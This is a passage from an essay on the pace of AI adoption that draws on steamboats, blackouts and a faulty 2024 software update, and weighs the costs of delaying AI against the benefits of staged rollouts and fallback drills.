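Extra time helps only if people use it to put safety measures in place. For the 38 years between two great blackouts, American utilities operated under rules that nobody could enforce. American plans for a GPS backup also stalled. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote of his own proposal that "we must make wise use of the time we gain".

Slow spread helps even without foresight, because operators can learn from small failures before large ones become possible. When a power cut stranded Waymo's cars in San Francisco, the company discovered the limits of its remote staff while the city could still manage without robotaxis. Much of the improvement in steamboats also came this way, through thousands of small changes by boilermakers, engineers and captains rather than through inventions.

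Experience may improve safety less with AI than it did with steamboats. Langlois and colleagues note that steamboat engines settled into a standard design early, which let builders improve it bit by bit. The design had its essential form by the late 1830s, so a lesson from one boiler applied to the next. AI companies release new models every few months, and a weakness that engineers have learned to work around in one model may be absent from its successor, which will have others. Many operators also share a supplier, so the first serious failure could be a large one. Gradual rollouts, in which a supplier updates a few customers before the rest, would let suppliers learn from some failures while they are still small. CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update, which was not released in stages, crashed millions of computers.

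Sarma and colleagues suggest a way to prepare without agreeing on how much time there is. Military planners prepare for a contingency if it is plausible and serious, without waiting for a consensus on its probability. Sarma and colleagues want AI policymakers to do the same and to set triggers in advance for reconsidering their plans. They also warn that yearly assessments would be too slow if very powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s. A useful trigger for dependence might be the first time an operator fails a drill in which it must run a critical service without AI. That is easier to observe than the year in which a country becomes dependent, and it shows which operator needs help.

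### What delay costs

Holding back a technology also harms people, and they are easy to overlook because they never receive the benefit. Amodei, who thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure only a few years later. He calls for a slower pace but opposes a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

In a hypothetical case, a diagnostic tool would save 200 lives a year, and a regulator could delay it for two years to fix a flaw. During the delay, 400 people would die whom the tool would have saved. If the flaw has a 10 per cent chance of causing a failure that kills 3,000 people, fixing it saves 300 lives on average, so the delay does more harm than good. If the chance is 20 per cent, fixing it saves 600 lives on average and the delay is worthwhile. Whether to delay therefore depends on the probability of failure,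 which is hardest to estimate when the technology is new.

Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it takes to learn to make very capable AI safe, and adoption lags cannot settle that question. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small while development continues. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slower progress. He doubts the United States could manage this without an agreement with China, and he would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to seek one.

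Many measures that protect against dependence don't delay adoption. A hospital can adopt an AI note-taking tool this year and still have its doctors type their own notes one day a month. A utility can let AI forecast demand while its engineers keep running the old method for comparison. These measures take some staff time, and the utility also learns whether the AI forecasts are better.
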